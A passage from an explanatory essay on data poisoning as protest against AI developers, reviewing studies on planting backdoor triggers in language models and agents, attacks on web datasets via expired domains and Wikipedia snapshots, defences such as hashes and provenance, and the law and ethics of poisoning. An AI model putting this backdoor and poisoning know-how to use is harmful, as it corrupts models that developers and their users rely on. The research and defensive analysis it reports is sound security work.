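Several groups may try to change the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In the worst cases, groups that succeeded almost every time on their own succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted.

This could happen even when the groups had different signals and different goals. In one test, each group used a character that appeared nowhere else in the data, but the software that splits text into tokens treated the two characters as identical, so the groups were unknowingly teaching the model contradictory rules. Two groups with the same goal did not noticeably hurt each other, even if they used different signals.

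*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to cover such conflicts by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the groups that have other goals and with how often those groups' data contains the first group's signal. For example, if a rival group also makes up 1% of users, and half of its altered résumés contain the first group's signal, the first group's guaranteed success falls from about 90% to about 40%. If the rival group is twice as large, the formula no longer guarantees any success.

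*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes that the company's training method matters too. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model and therefore limits the influence that small groups depend on.

### Planting a hidden trigger

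A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted through training data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Earlier studies measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If a backdoor required a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to supply much more poisoned data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

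The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared how predictable its continuations were. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data, they also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. Neither change made much difference to the number of documents needed.

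They then tested other behaviours and later stages of training. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a trigger that switched the output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage, and phrases that resembled the trigger did not cause the switch. The number also mattered more when they fine-tuned an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

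The formula from Hardt and colleagues suggests why the size of the dataset matters so little. Its term ξ(1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary records that contain the signal, divided by the number of records the group supplies. If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, that ratio stays at zero even after adding another billion ordinary pages. The formula describes classifiers, so this is only an analogy, and it doesn't explain why 250 documents worked when 100 did not.

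Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading models, and that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted early survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant.

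In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%.

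That experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the 250 documents. When the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. That is close to the amount used in the 2025 study. A complex backdoor may therefore need no more text than a simple one to work occasionally, but much more to work reliably.

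It is less clear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that poisoning succeeded more often in larger models. *PoisonForge* (2026), which tested fine-tuning on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, found no consistent relationship between size and success. In its tests, ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 gave an average success rate of 38.8%.

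### Why a trigger is not general damage

The 2025 study that inspired Poison Fountain showed that a few hundred bad pages could plant a backdoor in a model, not that they could ruin it. A model with such a backdoor writes gibberish after a rare phrase, which almost nobody will type by accident, and otherwise behaves as usual.

Souly and colleagues measured how much less predictable a model's text became when they added the trigger. A model that always wrote gibberish would have shown no such change, so they would have counted general damage as a failure.

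Later results also show that a backdoor has little effect on other tasks. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. In *PoisonForge*, the poisoned models stayed within one percentage point of the originals on three standard tests.

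General damage is harder because false data about a common subject has to compete with a lot of correct data. Suppose a training dataset contains 100,000 correct programs for sorting a list, and protesters add 250 faulty ones. Only about one sorting program in 400 is wrong, so the model will still learn that the correct version is much more likely. Carefully designed poison can do more damage than its share of the data would imply, as Nightshade did, but even Nightshade needed more altered pictures when there were more clean ones. Sorting is also only one of thousands of things a programming model can do.

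Poison Fountain's errors also vary from one document to the next, so they don't teach a model one consistent rule the way the 250 documents in the backdoor study did. The errors might still make a model slightly less reliable. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without Poison Fountain's output and comparing how often each writes faulty code.

False documents are more likely to do harm on subjects that few people write about. If the web has only 50 pages about an obscure piece of software, 250 false ones would make up five-sixths of a model's training data about it. People who ask the model about the software might get bad advice, while the model's benchmark scores would probably stay the same.

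## What poisoning by protesters means for training-data security

A website owner who sends faulty code to crawlers creates a security problem for the developer that collects it, whatever her reasons. Security researchers describe such problems with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they can change and what the defender controls. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "training data control" for an attacker's ability to insert or alter some of the training examples. A protester can do this through her own web pages, but she doesn't control the filters, the training software or the decision to release the model.

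The table shows where false data can enter and what a developer can do at each stage.

| Stage | Who could add false data | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Website owners, and anyone who can edit a page | Choose sources and record where each item came from |
| Downloading from a list of addresses | Whoever controls each address that day | Check that each file matches the original |
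| Filtering | Staff or contractors with access to the dataset | Remove duplicates, run code, check facts, restrict access |
| Fine-tuning and human feedback | People who write or rate sample answers | Vet contributors and compare their work |
| Release | Nobody, but earlier poison can now take effect | Test the model, monitor it and limit what it can do |

### Protesters, criminals and states

Criminals and states usually need the poisoned model to seem normal. Cloudflare's *What is AI data poisoning?* describes an attacker who wants an email filter to let certain malicious links through but otherwise work as expected. A foreign government might want chatbots to spread propaganda in one country. Both plans fail if the victim notices and stops using the model. The people behind Poison Fountain, by contrast, openly want models to get worse.

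Developers get warning of poisoning because protesters discuss it publicly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use public posts about tarpits and poisoning services to decide which addresses to exclude. But a list built from the Reddit posts they collected would have missed most of the generated text they found in Common Crawl, because about 88% of it came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer that none of those posts disclosed. Anyone who looks up Iocaine can easily find those two sites, but a volunteer's website might not be easy to find.

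Protesters also need less skill than other attackers, because someone else has built the tools. But ready-made tools are less precise, and some of Poison Fountain's documents contain no detectable error. A state can test its poison on copies of a model, break into a company's systems or recruit an employee. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers attackers who give a model a "secret loyalty" to a person or government. It argues that such loyalties could become catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. No known protest tool is designed to do anything similar.

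A volunteer's server will keep sending crawlers to Poison Fountain until someone changes its settings, even if she loses interest in the campaign. Some protesters would stop if a company paid them or left their work alone, but developers have no comparable way to satisfy a criminal who wants to get malicious links past a filter.

### Datasets that anyone could change for $60

The best-known demonstration that outsiders could alter large training datasets came from research unrelated to protest. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because their publishers can't afford to store the pictures or lack permission to distribute them. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of those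 websites' domain names had expired, so whoever bought the names could put different pictures at the listed addresses.

In 2023, $60 would have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only an error message. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of attempts, the attack made the model misidentify a picture they had chosen in advance.

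They found a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles twice a month. An edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way if nothing else stopped the edits, and into a larger share in most of the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited the expired names, and found none.

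Dataset builders can prevent the image attack with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the downloader can discard any file that no longer matches. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added hashes after the researchers warned them, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. In 2024 the non-profit LAION reissued its largest dataset to remove links to suspected child abuse images (LAION, 2024). The new version lists a hash for each image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

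Other builders have been slower to adopt such hashes, and three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first published their findings had none. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, which its publishers still distribute as a list of links because of copyright and bandwidth. The download software rejected incomplete files and error pages, but these checks would not catch a complete picture that someone had substituted for the original.

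Checking hashes can also discard harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of a 2018 dataset with the versions online five years later. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still there, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Website owners often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. A strict hash check would therefore have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures, most of them probably harmless.

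### When the page's owner does the poisoning

Hashes protect a dataset from someone who takes over an honest owner's web address. They don't help if the owner serves poison the first time a crawler visits, because the dataset builder then calculates the hash from the poisoned file, which will pass every later check. An owner can also send the poisoned version only to crawlers, so an employee who inspects the page in a browser will see nothing wrong.

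IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, acknowledges that web-crawled datasets have no trusted curators and no verified originals to compare with. It suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites with the same material. But consensus also excludes honest work that appears only once, such as a local reporter's article or an illustrator's drawing, and developers often need this rare material most.

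The spread of protest also weakens developers' long-held assumption that nearly everyone who publishes a page wants it to be right. Honest mistakes vary, so training on many pages mostly averages them out. If thousands of site owners supply bad data on purpose, developers can no longer treat errors as accidents. So far, though, Zhang and colleagues have found no Poison Fountain output in Common Crawl that came from a volunteer's website.

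### Records, duplicates and tests of correctness

The agencies first advise developers to take data from trusted and, where possible, authoritative sources and to keep detailed records of how they obtained and changed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). A short list of trusted sources can work well for a medical model trained on journals, but it would exclude most of the web from a general chatbot's training data.

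Provenance records, which show where data came from, help a developer find poison later, though they don't keep it out. When Zhang and colleagues discovered a page from the Nepenthes maze in FineWeb, its timestamp matched a Common Crawl capture to the second, which confirmed its origin. Once a developer with such records learns that a site serves poison, it can delete everything from that address and work out which models trained on it, but repairing those models is a separate and more expensive job.

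Removing duplicates takes few resources, and most developers already do it to avoid wasting computing power. It works against poisoning tools that reuse their pages. For example, Common Crawl had made 179 captures of pages from one blogger's tarpit, but only 55 were distinct. Removing duplicates does nothing against Poison Fountain, whose 14 captured documents were all distinct.

Checking whether the material is correct addresses the problem more directly, but quick checks are not enough. Of Poison Fountain's programs, 99.7% were syntactically valid. Its Python code referred to nonexistent parts of the standard library about as often as genuine code did (3.4% of files, compared with 3.8%). A developer would have to run each program and check that it does what it is supposed to do.

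A company that trains large models can afford to run the code. At one second each, 100 million programs would take about 28,000 hours of processor time. Knowing what each program should output is harder, because many come without tests or a clear description. A language model could write the tests, and one that can run the code might find more errors than the models that Zhang and colleagues asked to label it. Facts are harder to check than code, especially recent or local ones that no reference work contains.

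Even perfect error-checking would miss some poisoned data, because poisoned data need not contain mistakes. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against poisoned examples that look statistically normal. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters that examine a whole dataset for suspicious patterns. The poison could survive even when the filters' designers knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve. Skilled attackers are more likely than protesters to use such methods, so a developer that learns to catch Poison Fountain's errors may still be vulnerable to other attackers.

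### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for damage after training, but it has to know what to look for. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. An expert told Fortune (2025) that when someone has engineered a model to be less helpful to certain groups, it is fairly easy to notice if the model has stopped answering, but harder if it is "just handicapped".

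Developers can supplement benchmarks with checks for particular dangers. The survey describes comparing a model's medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. This can flag an implausible answer whatever its cause, but only in fields where someone has built and maintained such a database. To counter hidden triggers, Souly and colleagues recommend searching the trained model for backdoors as well as filtering its data, and suggest that further training on clean data may remove some backdoors.

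The Forethought note proposes that a company record all its training data in a way that nobody could secretly alter, so that its auditors could use the records to decide what to test. The author suspected in January 2026 that leading companies were auditing finished models without yet doing this. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI, likewise recommends verifying sources and then continuing to monitor a model's output for anomalies.

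NIST warns that detecting poison in a large body of training data may be very difficult, and advises treating the model itself as an untrusted component. For example, a hospital could let a coding assistant write a program but not run it on patients' records until an engineer had reviewed it. This restriction limits harm from any cause, including ordinary mistakes, but the review uses some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

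### Who is harmed if poisoning works

A large AI company can compare each new model with the previous one and decline to release the new one if it is worse. The company then loses the cost of training, which may be considerable. Damage that the company's tests catch will therefore mostly hurt the company, while subtler damage will reach the people who use the model.

Suppose a model has learned from faulty examples to get an unusual date calculation wrong. An experienced programmer might notice the error, but the manager of a small clinic who asks the model for an appointment reminder script probably won't, and some patients may miss their appointments. The manager had no part in the developer's web crawling and may not know about it.

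TechRadar argues that AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are at greater risk than ChatGPT because they often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. A given number of false records makes up a larger share of a small dataset, but a hospital that trains on its own records won't collect a protester's web page. It is more likely to inherit a problem from a general model it adapts. The IC3 guidance warns of this risk and advises customers to ask model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material.

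Small developers and academic groups are more exposed than large companies because they depend on public datasets and can't afford elaborate checks. The guidance recommends that organizations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. A university laboratory could then have to give up Common Crawl and build on a large company's finished model. A successful poisoning campaign might therefore strengthen the companies it targeted.

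Poisoned data can also harm science without changing a model's weights. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) found that false datasets could mislead AI systems that do research by finding and analysing public datasets, and warned that someone could use this to manufacture scientific fraud on a large scale. The researchers kept their poisoned data off the public internet and fed it to the AI systems through a special tool. Poison Fountain's developer has taken no such precaution, because the project depends on public release.

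Defenders of poisoning reply that the harm falls on companies that take what others have refused to give. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper about disguising human writing, calls data poisoning an approximate response to unequal data ownership, data exploitation and privacy violations. "If everyone wants your data, oblige them," it suggests, though it rejects vigilantism. In atomic128's Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain*, one participant argued that companies should get real data if they pay for it and poison if they steal it. Another objected that Poison Fountain itself doesn't say this.

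The reply is most convincing when a website publishes a clear refusal and serves poison only to crawlers that ignore it. The public sites that Zhang and colleagues examined did not work this way. Poison Fountain's address returns generated text even when a crawler requests its robots.txt file, so a crawler that follows such files finds no instruction to stay out. The Nepenthes site bans crawlers from its downloads but not from its maze. Neither site had barred Common Crawl's crawler from the pages it copied.

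A refusal would not protect later users either. If a crawler ignores the file and its operator publishes what it collected, a student who downloads the dataset gets the poisoned data without having ignored the file. Defenders of poisoning can argue that the operator is to blame for passing it on, and they may be right, but the student still has the faulty data.

### Permission as a security measure

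If some people poison data because companies take it without permission, companies might get safer data by asking first. A newspaper that licenses its archive has a reason to supply accurate copies, because it would lose the income if the buyer found them corrupted. The contract can require the newspaper to check the files, report break-ins and pay for damage. The buyer also knows whom to contact when something looks wrong.

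Permission from owners can also remove the weakness that Carlini and colleagues exploited. Dataset builders publish links instead of pictures partly because of copyright. If the owners agree to redistribution, a builder can publish fixed copies, which nobody can change later by buying an expired domain name. Fixed copies would also avoid the loss of pictures that owners have merely resized.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that scraped datasets may contain material designed to poison models as well as copyrighted or personal information, and that their size makes them hard to audit for either. It advises companies to require suppliers to verify the integrity of their data and confirm that they obtained it lawfully.

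Yet much of the security benefit comes from knowing where the data came from, which is possible without a licence. A developer can get old public-domain books from a library, record their hashes and check the text against printed copies. A discussion forum, by contrast, might license millions of posts that its members wrote under false names, leaving the buyer unsure who wrote them or whether the writers wanted to help. A member who objects to the deal could start posting false answers.

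NIST warns that attackers can also poison commissioned data, such as the examples and ratings that developers collect from large numbers of people for the later stages of training. A contributor who is underpaid or has come to oppose the work may have a motive to do so, and more direct access than any website owner. *Data poisoning for dummies* lists espionage, activism and personal grievance among the reasons an employee might corrupt data. Cloudflare considers insiders harder to detect and stop than outsiders. One supporter of Poison Fountain has said that its supporters include employees of AI companies. If so, licensing websites' data would not address the risk those employees pose, though there is no evidence that any of them has tampered with data at work.

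A partial switch to licensed data would protect a developer better against today's protesters than against a skilled attacker with a specific aim. Suppose an attacker spread 1,000 documents that teach the same hidden trigger evenly across the developer's crawled pages. Replacing half the pages with clean licensed text would leave about 500 of them, twice as many as it took to plant a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments. The same switch should do much more to weaken general errors of the kind Poison Fountain produces, because correct examples counteract them, and the switch would both halve the errors and add good data.

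Training on licensed archives would not change the minds of people who want to stop AI altogether, but it would give them fewer ways to get their material into a model. Companies would still crawl the web for recent events and obscure subjects that no licensed archive covers, where a few false pages can do the most damage.

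## Whether resistance is justified, and whether deployment is legitimate

Whether resistance is justified doesn't depend only on whether the deployment is legitimate. An artist can be right to resist a legitimate AI product, or can use wrongful methods to resist an illegitimate one. Deployment is legitimate if the people affected have good reason to accept the decision as rightly made, which may not be the case even if the decision is legal or popular.

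Resistance to a decision does not show that the decision is illegitimate. *A Duty to Resist* (Delmas, 2018), a philosopher's defence of breaking the law to oppose injustice, gives the example of officials and civilians in the American South who resisted federal orders to end racial segregation. Their resistance was widespread and determined, but the orders were still legitimate.

### When breaking the law can be right

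The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change the law or government policy. The protester gives fair notice and accepts the legal consequences, which helps convince others that she is sincere. She appeals to the majority's sense of justice and may warn people, but her act "is not itself a threat".

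An act can fit this definition and still be wrong. Rawls thought civil disobedience should normally target a clear and serious injustice, such as denying a minority the vote, and come only after ordinary political appeals have failed. Groups with equally good claims may have to limit their protests if acting all at once would damage just institutions. Protesters also have to consider harm to innocent people.

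Rawls thought people should usually settle economic disputes through ordinary politics, because the answers depend on statistics and predictions that reasonable people dispute. The disagreement over how many jobs AI will destroy is an example. An illustrator's complaint that a company copied her work without asking is closer to a claim about rights, though people also disagree about her rights over a picture she published.

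Many philosophers find these conditions too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, some accept protests against private targets such as banks and health insurers, and some reject the requirement to give advance notice because notice lets the authorities prevent the protest. Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion is acceptable. Martin Luther King came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them. The dispute over coercion matters here because most resistance to AI works by imposing costs on a company.

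Delmas also defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be covert, anonymous, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive. She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law can sometimes require people to break it. For example, if people should obey because everyone benefits from a fair system of cooperation, they also have a duty to resist when the system exploits some of its members. Her examples of uncivil activists include a group of more than 6,000 people in France who vowed to destroy genetically modified crops.

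In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai similarly argues that if civil disobedience is ever justified, uncivil disobedience sometimes is too. Neither philosopher thinks a sincere motive is enough. According to a review of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she refers at various points to proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success.

### Whether poisoning is illegal

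These theories are about breaking the law. A lawful act doesn't need the same defence, though it can still be wrong. An artist who alters her own drawing before posting it probably breaks no law. The Australian Federal Police are helping to develop a tool that alters pictures to make them harder to misuse, according to their *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*. They would be unlikely to do so if altering one's own pictures were itself a crime.

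The law is less clear when someone means to damage a company's model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law in the United States, makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program.

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, concluded that poisoning probably violates this part of the law, but they were considering a registered user who sends bad examples to a service that learns from its users. Trolls did this in 2016 to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages. A website owner, by contrast, sends her page only when a crawler requests it.

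A prosecutor could answer that her server still transmits the page. Courts have read the law broadly, and *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (2018) describes a court that applied the law to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. Having a cause is no defence either. When a housebuilder sued a labourers' union, an appeals court held that flooding a business with calls and emails could count as damage because it made the company's systems harder to use.

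Intent would be easier to prove against Poison Fountain, whose stated aim is to inflict damage, than against an artist who uses Glaze to prevent imitation. The amount of harm would be harder to prove. A civil claim or a serious charge usually requires at least $5,000 of loss, unless the act endangers health or safety or affects many computers. The cost of investigating can count towards that sum, but a company would struggle to trace $5,000 of loss to one illustrator's image.

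A website owner has a better defence against a charge of unauthorized access, which is a separate offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a test that *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) describes as "gates up-or-down", which depends on whether a technical barrier kept the person out. The website owner doesn't bypass any barrier, because the company's crawler visits her site.

British law may be easier to apply to poisoning. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorized act intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness is also enough, and the Act sets no minimum loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that posting a page on one's own website is an unauthorized act in relation to the developer's computer.

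An AI company could also sue people who have accepted its terms for breach of contract if those terms forbid interference with its service. An illustrator with a ChatGPT account may have accepted such terms, but a court would have to decide whether a picture on her own website interferes with ChatGPT.

Her most appealing defence is that the crawler took what she had asked it not to take. A robots.txt file has little legal force by itself, but Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* reports that some websites' terms of use provide grounds to sue crawlers under the same anti-hacking law. Courts are sceptical of terms a visitor never signed. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free* suggests Reddit may have a better argument, which is that a sophisticated AI company cannot claim ignorance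 of terms it knew about.

Even if the company was wrong to copy the page, the page's owner isn't necessarily entitled to damage its model. Bick (2024), writing for lawyers, calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique", but courts limit self-help. In 1971 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a thief who had set off a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse. The case is only a loose analogy, because courts protect human life much more strictly than software, but it shows that a wrongdoer can still win damages from someone who set a trap for him. A website that never asked crawlers to stay away couldn't use the self-help defence at all.

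No court seems to have decided whether posting poisoned material on one's own website breaks these laws. It is also unclear whether a company could add together the damage done by thousands of people, or hold the maker of a poisoning tool responsible.

### A strike, a cloaked drawing, Nightshade and Poison Fountain

All four of these acts are non-violent in the ordinary sense, but they differ in other ways that matter to Rawls and Delmas.

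| | Lawful strike | Drawing cloaked with Glaze | Picture altered with Nightshade | Page from Poison Fountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it illegal? | No | Probably not | Unsettled | Unsettled, but intent is easier to prove |
| Is it public? | Yes | The artist may be known, but the change is hidden | The artist may be known, but the change is hidden | The aim is public, but most participants are not |
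| Do participants accept the consequences? | They lose pay | There are probably no legal consequences | Depends on the artist | Anonymity makes it hard to hold them to account |
| Who may be harmed? | The employer, the strikers and sometimes the public | Mainly people who want to imitate the artist | The developer, and users if it misses the damage | The developer, and users if it misses the damage |

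A lawful strike is open, and it ends when the two sides agree. It is also a threat, so it would not fit Rawls's idea of civil disobedience even if it were illegal. But lawful strikers don't need his justification for breaking the law, because their strike is legal. They still have to consider harm to the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a legal strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism, and a therapists' strike could similarly leave patients without care.

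Cloaking a drawing is easier to justify. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) treats Glaze and Nightshade as self-defence. That description fits Glaze well, because an imitator has no strong claim to a usable sample of an artist's work.

Nightshade is harder to justify as self-defence, because it can affect everyone who uses a model trained on the altered images. Ben Zhao, one of the Chicago computer scientists who developed it, told Communications of the ACM that it would affect companies that scrape pictures "despite opt-out lists and other measures". If so, a company could avoid the harm by respecting artists' opt-outs, but someone who later downloads the company's dataset could not.

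*Data poisoning* (Thomson and Angus, 2023) suggests seeing poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights, but acknowledges that people could also use the poisoning tool Nightshade simply to disrupt a service. Rawls would object that poisoning depends on concealment. An artist could partly meet this objection by saying on her website that she has altered her pictures.

Delmas's theory allows concealment, but an artist relying on it would still need to show that the harm is proportionate and that the tactic has a reasonable chance of working. The second is now hard to show because software can detect Nightshade. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* argues that such tools still have symbolic value because they unite artists against a common opponent. That may be true, but artists could get much of the same value from a public campaign that doesn't damage anyone's model.

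Rawls held that civil disobedience can't rest solely on self-interest. Poison Fountain, whose stated purpose is to protect humanity, meets this condition more easily than a dispute over pay might. But it aims to damage AI systems rather than persuade the majority, and the volunteers who spread its output can stay hidden, which makes it closer to what Rawls called militant action. He thought such action was sometimes justified, but he associated it with people who consider the whole political system deeply unjust.

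A supporter could reply, in the spirit of Delmas, that a threat to the human species justifies far more than a threat to illustrators' income. If machine intelligence does pose that threat, the reply has some force. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect Poison Fountain to stop AI development. If it only made some models less reliable, it could put the people who depend on them at greater risk.

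### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University argue in a 2026 article republished by Stuff that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with the state's approval, damage people's rights to privacy, copyright, safe work or education. They place it in a tradition that includes the Montgomery bus boycott and workplace sabotage, such as farm workers breaking machinery and hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They also cite Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system. HIIG likewise compares resistance to AI with civil disobedience because both express a commitment to ethical or democratic principles.

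The argument correctly separates law from ethics, since a court could convict someone for poisoning a model even if she had good moral reasons. Its use of Rawls is less convincing because he was describing open protest "used with due restraint and sound judgment", whereas most poisoning works only if nobody notices it. Rosa Parks, by contrast, refused to give up her seat in front of the driver and other passengers, and the police arrested her. Delmas's theory would support the article's conclusion better than Rawls's.

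The salt in the sugar bowl also harms a bystander, because the workers' dispute is with the hotel but a guest drinks the coffee. Tanner and her colleagues themselves raise a similar objection to data poisoning. People trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the misinformation it is meant to resist. Their article also overstates how easy poisoning is, because it presents the 250-document backdoor as general damage to a model's output.

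### What the Luddites wanted

People often use "Luddite" to mean someone who hates new technology. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. HIIG describes them as opponents of machinery that displaced labour, which some of them were.

In his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm described some machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire attacked knitting frames belonging to employers who cut their pay or produced cheap, badly made stockings. They did not object to the frames themselves, which they had used for generations. Strikes were hard to organize because the knitters worked in scattered villages and the law banned unions. Breaking a frame stopped production and prevented anyone else from taking over the work.

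The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to particular machines that could replace most of them. But E. P. Thompson showed in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that they had also tried other methods. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trade, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. People in the trade also proposed introducing the machines gradually and taxing machine-finished cloth to support men who lost their work. Thompson saw the conflict as a dispute over whether employers could ignore the customs and laws that had protected workers.

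Machine-breaking was often a form of bargaining, and even workers who opposed a machine might accept it on certain terms. This doesn't excuse everything the Luddites did, such as the murder of the mill owner William Horsfall by Yorkshire Luddites in 1812. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death that year.

Nightshade's designers were bargaining, like the Nottinghamshire knitters, whereas the people behind Poison Fountain don't want a deal. The Luddites also had fewer alternatives to sabotage. Most couldn't vote, and they couldn't legally form a union. An American screenwriter can do both, so she would find it harder to argue that sabotage was her last resort. A freelance illustrator with no union and no registered copyrights has a somewhat better argument, though she can still vote and campaign.

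### Consent, payment and a voice

When philosophers discuss legitimacy, they usually mean the legitimacy of governments. Delmas explains that some think a government is legitimate only if the people it rules have consented, while most require just, effective and democratic institutions. An AI company doesn't govern anyone, but people disagree about its legitimacy in a similar way. Some think a developer needs the consent of the people whose work it uses, and others think it only needs to obey laws made by an elected legislature.

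The case against the legitimacy of deployment starts with consent and payment. The illustrator posted her heron for people to look at, not to help build a product that competes with her. Taylor and colleagues also object to unequal treatment. For decades, technology platforms strictly enforced powerful corporations' copyrights at the expense of independent artists such as fan-fiction writers and music remixers. AI companies then trained on independent artists' work without regard for their consent. Opting out now does not fully answer this complaint because, as Yacura points out, OpenAI's form covers only future datasets.

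The other complaint is that people harmed by deployment have no say in it. A copy editor may lose her job to a model that never trained on her work. She cannot appeal to consent in the same way, because no economy could function if everyone needed permission from the competitors they might harm. Typists, for example, had no veto over word processors. She can more reasonably ask for a say in how her employer introduces the software, and for help if she loses her job.

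Defenders of deployment can point out that AI companies operate legally in most respects, though courts have disagreed about whether training is legal. Hundreds of millions of people also choose to use these companies' products. This is good evidence that users find the products valuable, but users cannot consent on behalf of other people affected by them, such as illustrators. Some use is also involuntary. Taylor and colleagues cite research on workers who have to use generative AI or risk losing their jobs.

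The benefits to other people are a stronger argument. Taylor and colleagues note, for example, that some disabled artists use generative AI to work in media that were previously inaccessible to them. Anyone who wants to abolish the technology has to explain why these artists should lose it. But the benefit comes from the model itself, so it would justify training on other artists' work without paying them only if paying would make such models unaffordable or much worse.

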